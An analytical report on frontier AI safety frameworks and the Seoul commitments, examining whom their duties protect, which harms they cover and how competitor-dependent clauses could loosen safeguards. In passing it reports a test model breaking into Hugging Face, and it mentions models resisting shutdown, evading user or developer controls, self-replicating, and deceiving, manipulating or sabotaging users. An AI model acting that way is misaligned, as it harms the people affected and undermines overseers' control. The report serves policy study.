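# Whom Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Bind: Duties to Users and the Public, and Duties Among Developers

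## What the frameworks are, and what it means to owe a duty

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its AI models, such as help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or AI systems escaping human control. A developer here is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and at least a dozen companies now have similar documents.

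Developers write these documents in the language of promises. They commit to test, to protect, and in some cases to stop. A promise is normally made to someone, and these could be made to users of the models, to people a model may harm even if they never use it, to governments, or to other developers. Who is owed the commitment matters most when a developer breaks or rewrites it, because no one needs a right to object until then.

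### How a framework works

Most frameworks cover biological weapons, for example. The developer first describes the danger, which is that someone with modest training uses a model to make a pathogen they could not have made alone. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which it will require stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes OpenAI's threshold. Under that threshold, a model counts as "High" in biology once it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known threat.

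Evaluators then test the model by asking it expert questions, or by giving two groups of people the same task, one with the model and one without, and comparing the results. They also try to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, and a thief could remove the refusals.

If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor requests automatically, restrict access, or tighten security around the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI commits not to deploy a "High" model until the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At a higher threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. Finally, the developer publishes some account of the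 results, often when it releases the model.

The cycle has to repeat because new abilities can appear unplanned. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic asked its audience to imagine that each new model of a car might spontaneously sprout a rocket boost. In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) said it would test for such surprises every three months, and also each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold by the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 while the evaluators worked. If a test gave a warning and the stronger safeguards were not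 ready, Anthropic would pause training.

Not every framework has all these parts. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve have safeguards on deployment, some provision for accountability, and a clause on how the company will update the document.

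### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

The idea came from ARC Evals, an evaluation group that later became METR, when governments were already asking for promises. In July 2023 the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented voluntary commitments by several AI companies and referred to their "duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public". Two months later Anthropic published its policy, which it described as a public commitment.

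A few companies had already published safety frameworks on their own when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea made doing so a shared commitment in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside firms such as China's Zhipu and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined later.

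METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number had more than doubled within that year. The count left out eight signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having published no framework. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish a full framework. It also urged DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not among the original sixteen signatories, to do the same. California and the European Union have made frameworks part of their legal requirements, but the Seoul text remains the closest thing to a shared statement of what developers have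 promised.

### Who promises what to whom

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The companies commit to assessing risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds (III), and set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV). In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They will also keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments (V).

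The commitments make clear who is promising, but not to whom. The two governments announced the commitments, and the UK press release describes the governments as having "secured" them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a commentary from the watchdog group the Midas Project, treats them as promises to world leaders. That fairly describes the occasion, but in the text the companies do not promise anything *to* the governments, the public or one another. Even paragraph VI, under the heading of accountability, commits them only to adhere to the earlier paragraphs and to develop *internal* accountability, with the roles and resources it requires.

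Outsiders appear in the two paragraphs on transparency. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, but they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", again "as appropriate", including the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. A model could harm a bystander in Kenya or Brazil as badly as anyone, but the paragraph does not name that person's government as a recipient.

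Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what this division could mean for security. A company might tell the public that it protects a training run well enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which of five recognised security levels it has reached and by what measures. There is good reason to withhold the full details from the public, since they would also help thieves, but this leaves the public with an assurance that only the government has the information to check.

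Paragraph VIII is weaker still. It commits the companies to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by explaining that it involves none of them.

### Benefiting from a duty and holding a claim

A duty can protect a person without being owed to that person. Teaching notes from Pomona College illustrate this with a case from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a version of that case, Ben promises Ana, who is going abroad, that he will look after her mother. The mother receives the meals and visits, but the promise entitles only Ana to insist that Ben keep it or to release him from it. Ben cannot release himself because, according to the notes, the person who bears a duty can end it only by performing it.

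The vocabulary for this comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* describes his analysis of rights as by far the most widely followed. Hohfeld noticed that lawyers used "a right" for four different things. One is a *claim*, which a person has when someone owes them a duty. If Ben owes Ana a duty to visit, Ana has a claim against Ben that he visit, and the duty and the claim cannot exist without each other. Another is a *power*, the ability to change such a relation, which Ana uses when she releases Ben from the duty.

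Hohfeld did not explain how to tell whose claim corresponds to a given duty, and philosophers still disagree. On the interest theory, the claim belongs, roughly, to the person whose interests the duty serves, so Ana's mother seems to have one. On the will theory, it belongs to whoever controls the duty, which is Ana. The will theory appears to leave babies without claims, since they cannot demand or waive anything, and the interest theory has difficulty with beneficiaries like the mother. Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, noted that many regard the debate as a stand-off and proposed combining the two theories.

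Readers of safety frameworks do not need to settle who counts as the holder of a right. Either way, who benefits from a commitment is a separate question from who can insist on it. In this report, a beneficiary is someone a duty is meant to protect, and a claim-holder is someone entitled to demand performance or seek a remedy for a breach.

### Four questions for any clause

Any clause of any framework can then face the same four questions:

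1. Whom does it bind?
2. Who benefits if the developer keeps it?
3. Who can demand that the developer keep it?
4. Who can alter or waive it?

For Ben's promise, the answers are, in order, Ben, the mother (and Ana, who worries less), Ana, and Ana. The answers are harder to find for the promise in Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be brought below the thresholds.

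It binds only the signatories, and each of them largely through its own judgement. A company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and goes ahead only if *it* assesses that the remaining risk stays below them. The signatories do not name the beneficiaries, but they can be inferred from the danger. If a company does not build a model that could help a terrorist, the people spared an attack benefit even if they would never have used the model. Rival developers may benefit as well, since a company that halts leaves the market to them.

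The text gives nobody the right to demand that signatories keep their commitments. Governments receive information and the public receives an explanation, but neither has a procedure for complaint, nor does a signatory that sees another continue past a threshold. Anyone with a claim would also have to show a breach. The signatories accept that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the frameworks often make this difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found commitments too vague to determine whether companies had kept them.

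The companies that made the promise to halt can also change it. In the preamble they warn that their "approaches" to the three outcomes may evolve, and say they will publish any changes and their reasons. Read strictly, this lets them change the means but not the outcomes. But they class all eight paragraphs as approaches, including the one that contains the promise to halt, so they could drop that promise as long as they published the change and explained why.

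Individual frameworks also let the developer change its own commitments, sometimes with more procedure. In the first RSP, Anthropic required its board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body it had set up, and promised to publish each change before acting on it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, from v1.0 in 2023 to v3.4.

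### Two readings

If no one outside the company clearly holds a claim, the purpose of the frameworks is open to dispute. Developers have described it in two ways.

On one reading, the frameworks mainly manage competition. A developer that slows down for safety may fall behind those that do not, so each has a reason to drop precautions it would keep if the others did too. Publishing a framework signals restraint and encourages other developers to do the same. When Anthropic (2023) announced the RSP, it hoped that wide adoption would create a "race to the top", and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said that the company would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Google DeepMind's general counsel welcomed the Seoul commitments for establishing best practices "among leading developers".

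Later events give this reading some support. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing conditions that depend on competitors. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, attributing the change to rivals "blazing ahead". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which, once one laboratory lowers its standards, the market rewards others for following. Like Ana's mother, the public would then be safer only as long as an understanding between other people lasts.

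The rival reading is that the frameworks protect the public and competition only makes this hard to do. The harms developers describe in them are mass death and devastation, and the safeguards restrict what users can get from a model and what thieves can steal. In the same announcement of the RSP, Anthropic likened its policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale, which "ultimately benefits customers". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The weakened pledges do not refute this reading, since people under pressure can fail to meet real duties. But anyone who accepts it has to explain why the public, whom the frameworks are supposed to protect, got no way to object.

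One footnote in the first RSP fits both readings. Anthropic decided to measure the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI, so that a rival's dangerous release could not loosen the standard for Claude. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", which is a concern about competitors. It also reasoned that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such risk acceptable from its own, which sounds much more like a duty to the people at risk.

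The two readings have different implications when a rival races ahead without safeguards. If a framework exists to secure mutual restraint, it no longer serves its purpose, and a developer may fairly set it aside. If it exists to protect bystanders, the developer's own model endangers them at least as much as before, so the duty stands. The developer might still reply that bystanders would be worse off if only reckless developers remained at the frontier. Anthropic left room for this argument in 2023. It said it could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling towards imminent catastrophe. It would first consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

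## Which harms and which people the frameworks cover

Two OpenAI frameworks cover harms of different scales. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

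Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about forty times higher than the newer one for deaths and two hundred times higher for money. But the newer threshold is stricter in two ways. It counts only deaths, while the Preparedness Framework also counts grave injuries, so a gas release that blinded 3,000 people and killed nobody would meet only the older threshold. The newer threshold also requires a single incident. A fraud that took $1,000 from each of 300 million people would cost $300 billion in total, enough to meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold, without any one incident coming near $1 billion.

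OpenAI uses these figures to choose which dangers to prepare for. If a capability could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, OpenAI brings it under the framework's tests and safeguards, which can also prevent much smaller harms. A developer may react to smaller harms too, as OpenAI did in 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The break-in came nowhere near the scale of thousands of deaths, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), it was one of two events that led OpenAI to start rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The other was a finding that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The figures and criteria in this section come from version 2, of April 2025, which OpenAI set out to replace.

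### Five criteria for a tracked risk

Under version 2, OpenAI measures a model's abilities in a few "Tracked Categories" at each covered release. A risk must meet all five criteria below to be included in a category. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform these criteria. The everyday examples show what each criterion excludes.

1. Plausible: someone must be able to identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. This leaves out diffuse effects, such as students slowly losing the ability to write without help. That may matter a great deal, but nobody can trace a path from it to mass death.
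2. Measurable: OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. Emotional dependence on a chatbot fits badly here, because it can take months to develop and depends on the person as well as the model.
3. Severe: the worst plausible case must reach the figures above. A wrong dose of medicine, a defamatory answer and a pensioner's lost savings all fall short.
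4. Net new: people must be unable to bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale or cost or with the same level of skill. Bad legal advice and phishing emails are older than chatbots, so they drop out unless AI takes them to a new scale or puts them within reach of new people.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to repair it. This leaves out a biased tool for screening job applications, whose effects build up over time and which an employer can correct.

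A single user's death is irremediable, but it does not meet the severity threshold. Severity alone does not qualify a risk for tracking either. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked group to its "Research Categories", partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The three remaining tracked categories were biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement injures nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks it because a rapid acceleration in AI research could outpace the company's ability to notice and control other dangers.

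### Persuasion leaves, manipulation returns

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that, until then, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI would therefore have had to delay releasing a model it rated above medium for persuasion.

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. It argued that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. It did not say which criteria they failed. They may fail several, because propaganda is old, usually works slowly, and does damage that is hard to express in deaths or dollars. It is less clear that they fail the fifth criterion, since a government that wins power through manipulation can do things that no later election will undo.

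OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to Fortune, some experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories and its attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

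A year later, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brought the subject back under the name "harmful manipulation", listing it beside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The framework describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

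OpenAI sets out three tiers of model ability for each of the other three harms but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back. OpenAI's previous framework, replaced in 2025, did have a rating for manipulation that would have blocked a release.

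OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is plausible because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and repetition, and a company can see these only once people are using the model. But monitoring protects the first people a campaign reaches only if someone notices the campaign in time.

Google DeepMind has put more weight on testing. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and its announcement refers to "expected harm at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations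 for this ability. Testing for manipulation is evidently possible, but that doesn't show how well such tests predict real-world harm.

Both companies mainly have in mind a person who uses a model to manipulate others. Neither definition fits very naturally when a chatbot, without anyone directing it, persuades a lonely user to stop seeing her friends. The chatbot has changed her behaviour, but it isn't part of a campaign, and the stakes are high only for her.

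### Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk" and uses the term to refer generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it is using the term in its plain meaning, and it leaves California's statutory thresholds to separate compliance documents. The closest the policy comes to a number is a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

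Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1 in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains that the company organises the framework around capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels".

| Framework | Risks covered | Severity threshold | How users appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Mostly as possible attackers; a lie to a user is a sign of a misaligned model |
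| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | As people who report incidents, whose data needs protection, and whose control a model may evade |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No figure; the most severe potential harms | As possible attackers, and as people a model might deceive, manipulate or sabotage |
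| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | "Severe harm" | As possible misusers, and among the people a model could manipulate |

METR also lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and a Microsoft document that is, confusingly, also called the Frontier Governance Framework.

Who is protected depends as much on which risks a framework covers as on its severity threshold. Both of OpenAI's frameworks and Google DeepMind's cover cyberattacks, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's framework and one of OpenAI's two cover manipulation, for example of voters.

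### Users as attackers and as people to protect

When OpenAI plans its safeguards, it considers two main sources that severe harm could come from: a misaligned model and "a malicious user". Against malicious users, OpenAI can go beyond refusals and monitoring by banning people who break its rules, checking customers' identities, and referring cases to the police. OpenAI applies these measures to its users, mostly to the benefit of potential victims elsewhere.

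Anthropic takes a similar view. For the most capable systems, it recommends that a developer argue convincingly that its models do not greatly increase the chance that any user, even one "backed by top-tier states", will cause a catastrophe. It also wants controls that would stop the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, from misusing these systems.

The frameworks do sometimes mention wrongs a model might do to users. Anthropic recommends, among other evidence, showing that models lack any propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". OpenAI counts "lying to the user to appease them" as evidence that a model is not following instructions properly. In both documents, though, deceiving a user about something minor matters chiefly as a sign that the model might also deceive its developer about something serious, which is what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

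OpenAI's newer document covers users somewhat better. It lists customer data among the assets its security programme protects, and it counts a model evading a user's controls, as well as its developer's, as loss of control. Users can also report possible incidents through support tickets and external reporting forms. OpenAI then assesses how serious the incident is, decides whom to notify inside the company, and considers whether it must tell the authorities. The document contains no promise to the user who sent the report.

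The frameworks still protect users from catastrophe, but as members of the public. If a safeguard prevents the release of a pathogen in Chicago, residents who use ChatGPT benefit in the same way as those who have never used it.

### Three invented harms

Suppose OpenAI models contribute to three harms in the same year. Leila follows a chatbot's advice about combining two medicines and damages her liver. A shipping company loses $200 million after a gang uses a model to break into its systems. In the third case, 60 people die in a single incident.

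Leila's injury falls outside the Preparedness Framework because it is far below the severity threshold, bad medical advice is not new, and the injury is unrelated to the three tracked categories. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't help her much either, since one injury is not a severe harm as the framework defines it and fits none of its four categories. She can send OpenAI a report, and the company's incident response plan is broad enough that someone may investigate. Any promise that the model would give safe advice has to come from outside these two frameworks.

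For the shipping company, the size of the loss matters less than how capable the model was. The $200 million loss is at most a thousandth of the damage the Preparedness Framework counts as severe, and a fifth of the $1 billion in the other document. But OpenAI lists cyber capability in both documents. If the model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, it would count as "High", and OpenAI would have to put safeguards against such misuse in place before releasing it. The shipping company would benefit from these safeguards even though its own loss was far too small to count as severe. If the gang used a weaker model to polish its emails and explain a well-known flaw, the Preparedness Framework would require no such safeguards.

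The Frontier Governance Framework applies its figure to each incident separately, which has an odd result. If the gang broke into a shared supplier and cost six companies $200 million each, the $1.2 billion in losses would pass the figure, but the same total from six separate break-ins would not.

Whether the frameworks cover the 60 deaths depends on the cause. Suppose first that a man with little training makes a nerve agent with a model's help and releases it in a station. The Frontier Governance Framework covers this risk because one incident causes more than 50 deaths, in a category that OpenAI assesses. The Preparedness Framework also covers it, even though 60 deaths fall short of "thousands", because OpenAI tracks chemical capability for its much larger worst case. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that gives novices meaningful help with such weapons.

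Suppose instead that an engineer relies on a model's faulty calculation, and a footbridge collapses with 60 people on it. The death toll is the same as before, again above 50. But OpenAI's document currently addresses only cyberattacks, chemical weapons, campaigns of manipulation and loss of control, so it doesn't cover bad engineering advice. The Preparedness Framework doesn't cover it either, which leaves the people on the bridge in much the same position as Leila.

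### Where ordinary harm to users is covered

OpenAI says that its wider safety work deals with many harms below the severity threshold, and Anthropic likewise leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the previous version, "complements" Google's other safety practices. For someone like Leila, it matters whether the developer has promised as much in this other work as in its framework.

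A usage policy is of limited use to someone who relies on a model for advice, because it mainly restricts what users may do with the product and lets the developer act against those who break the rules. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, for example, protects voters from OpenAI's customers but does not commit OpenAI to giving good advice.

A model behaviour specification comes closer. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026 and, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports, organised it around five values that include minimising harm, honesty and care. Under the revised text, models should be open about what they don't know, which might have prevented the harm to Leila's liver. But OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods to fix this. OpenAI therefore works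 towards the Model Spec while its models are already in use, whereas under the Preparedness Framework it can't deploy a "High" model until the safeguards are good enough.

The most specific promises concern minors. OpenAI writes in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility for safe access should not fall primarily on parents or young people, and that companies "have a responsibility to build products with appropriate safeguards by default". Neither of its two frameworks states a duty to users as plainly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that August, when, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), it faced a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people.

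Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, then tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* describes the results. Researchers used new accounts linked to parents to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour at a time, and none of these conversations triggered an alert to a parent. Older accounts with weeks of relevant history did trigger alerts. ChatGPT failed to direct the teenager to appropriate help in more than a quarter of the situations that experts had designed to require it. It did refuse explicit sexual roleplay. The group recommended that OpenAI restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had fixed the problems.

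At the end of October, OpenAI announced further measures. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, the company will give teenagers less practical information about weapons, improve its estimates of users' ages, and let ChatGPT end conversations with anyone who seems fixated on violence. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will also publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months after that.

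In some ways these commitments are firmer than those in the frameworks. Parents can check whether an alert arrives, but hardly anyone can check whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a pathogen. OpenAI will also report on its progress at regular intervals. However, the reported measures include no equivalent of the promise to hold back a "High" model until its safeguards are sufficient. An outside group had to propose such a condition for teenagers after the product was already in use.

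### Whether the bar should be so high

OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Few people can test a model for help with pathogens, and if they also had to review every complaint about bad advice, they would do both jobs badly. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its own policy focused on its most central measures against catastrophe.

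A better argument is that some harms are much harder to remedy than others. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the developer can correct it, a court may award compensation, and the next patient may be safer as a result. These remedies are of little use after a pandemic. OpenAI notes that experience from past releases is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them. A company cannot learn by trial and error if the first error kills a million people, so there is good reason to reserve the strictest precautions for such cases.

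But this argument is about irreversible harm, whereas a severity threshold measures the amount of harm. A teenager's death is irreversible even if the developer later corrects the model. Small harms can also add up. If a model used by hundreds of millions of people gave dangerous medical advice to a tiny proportion of them, it could injure thousands, one at a time, without anyone recognising a catastrophe. The Preparedness Framework's figure might include these injuries, since it doesn't require a single incident, but the criterion that the harm be net new would probably exclude them.

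The argument from attention supports spending more effort on the gravest risks, but it does not justify setting no release conditions for lesser ones, especially when a different team could apply them.

But lowering the figure would not do much by itself. OpenAI's figure went from thousands of deaths to 50, yet for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the company still looks for nearly the same abilities. It describes the second tier of its newer framework in almost the same words as the "High" threshold of the older one. To protect Leila or the people on the footbridge, OpenAI would have to add bad advice to its list of risks and say how unreliable a model must be for the company to withhold it.

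## Promises that depend on what other developers do

Even where a framework covers a danger, it may contain competitor-dependent commitments, whose strength varies with what other developers do. For example, OpenAI might keep strict safeguards on a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. It has reserved the right to relax them if another company releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to hold back its most powerful models only if its rivals are well behind or can show that their own models are safe.

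### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, covers marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given the models others have already released. The section applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in a tracked category, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could make severe harm more likely and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. For example, someone whom ChatGPT refuses could ask the other model.

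OpenAI's new framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards. This is narrower than Fortune's 2025 report suggests, which said the framework could allow a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only in the same capability area, so a rival's unprotected biology model would not allow it to relax its defences against cyberattacks. A rival's release also does not change whether an OpenAI model counts as "High" in biology, because that threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021.

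OpenAI's framework is less clear about what could change for a "Critical" model. Its rule is to halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, and section 4.3 mentions adjusting safeguards but not resuming work.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done what the clause describes, but it doesn't say what evidence would be enough. Anyone can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but a company's monitoring and customer checks are mostly invisible from outside. A tester who gets a dangerous answer may not know that the company would soon have closed a real attacker's account. If the rival has developed the model but not released it, confirmation would probably need a leak or the rival's cooperation. This difficulty benefits the public, because OpenAI has to keep its safeguards in place until it has confirmation.

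Even after confirming the facts, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only on three conditions:

- It assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework, judges whether each dangerous model has sufficient safeguards. Under section 4.2, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The three conditions don't apply to this ordinary judgement, so the group could accept moderate safeguards, partly because a rival's model is already available, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered anything. OpenAI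 promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might include the comparison, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes about its safeguards.

When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document therefore did not replace the clause.

### How far safeguards could fall

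If OpenAI's safeguards had a strength of 10 on an invented scale and the rival's had a strength of 4, OpenAI could drop to 5, or even 4.1, and still be "more protective". The clause sets no minimum gap and no floor, so if the rival later fell to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. OpenAI also has to exceed only the developer that triggered the clause, so it could stay at 5 and comply even if a third company were at 7.

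The rule does prevent one kind of downward spiral. If two careful developers adopt it and a reckless one is at 4, both may drop to 5, but neither can then use the other's drop to justify going lower. They stop just above the worst developer in the market for as long as that developer remains at 4.

Any remaining limit has to come from the condition about overall risk. To see when it would apply, suppose a safeguard's strength is the number of attackers it stops out of ten. Ten attackers try the rival's model first, and it stops four, so six succeed. The four who failed then try OpenAI's model. If its safeguard has strength 10, it stops all four, and the total number of successful attackers stays at six.

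At strength 5, the result depends on how many of those four OpenAI's safeguards still stop. If the safeguards stop half of any group, two of the four get through and the total rises from six to eight. An increase of a third seems clearly meaningful, so OpenAI could not make the change. But if the weakened safeguards still stop everyone the rival's would, the total stays at six and the change is permissible. Real systems probably fall between these cases, since two models have different weaknesses and a trick that fails on one may work on the other. OpenAI makes this assessment itself and doesn't define "meaningfully".

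The comparison also starts from a world in which the rival has already let six attackers through. The condition stops OpenAI from adding much to that number but does not require it to offset those six.

Public acknowledgement of the reduction would let other developers, governments and journalists learn of it and object. However, OpenAI does not promise advance notice or say who will receive the information that validates its claim. Some of that information may be better kept private, because a detailed public account of how poorly a rival protects its model would tell attackers which model to use.

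### What Anthropic promises regardless of rivals

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, from May 2025, opens by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. That sentence doesn't mention competitors, but Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that a footnote made an exception involving them. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency. In version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic broadened it to any case in which another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would make a case to the US government for regulatory action.

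In version 3.0 of its safety framework (February 2026), Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. The table below summarises both the plans and the recommendations as of July 2026 (version 3.4). "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards it activated in May 2025.

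| Capability | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including automated filters and access controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend such protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same kind of argument, covering well-funded expert teams |
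| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk in public Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
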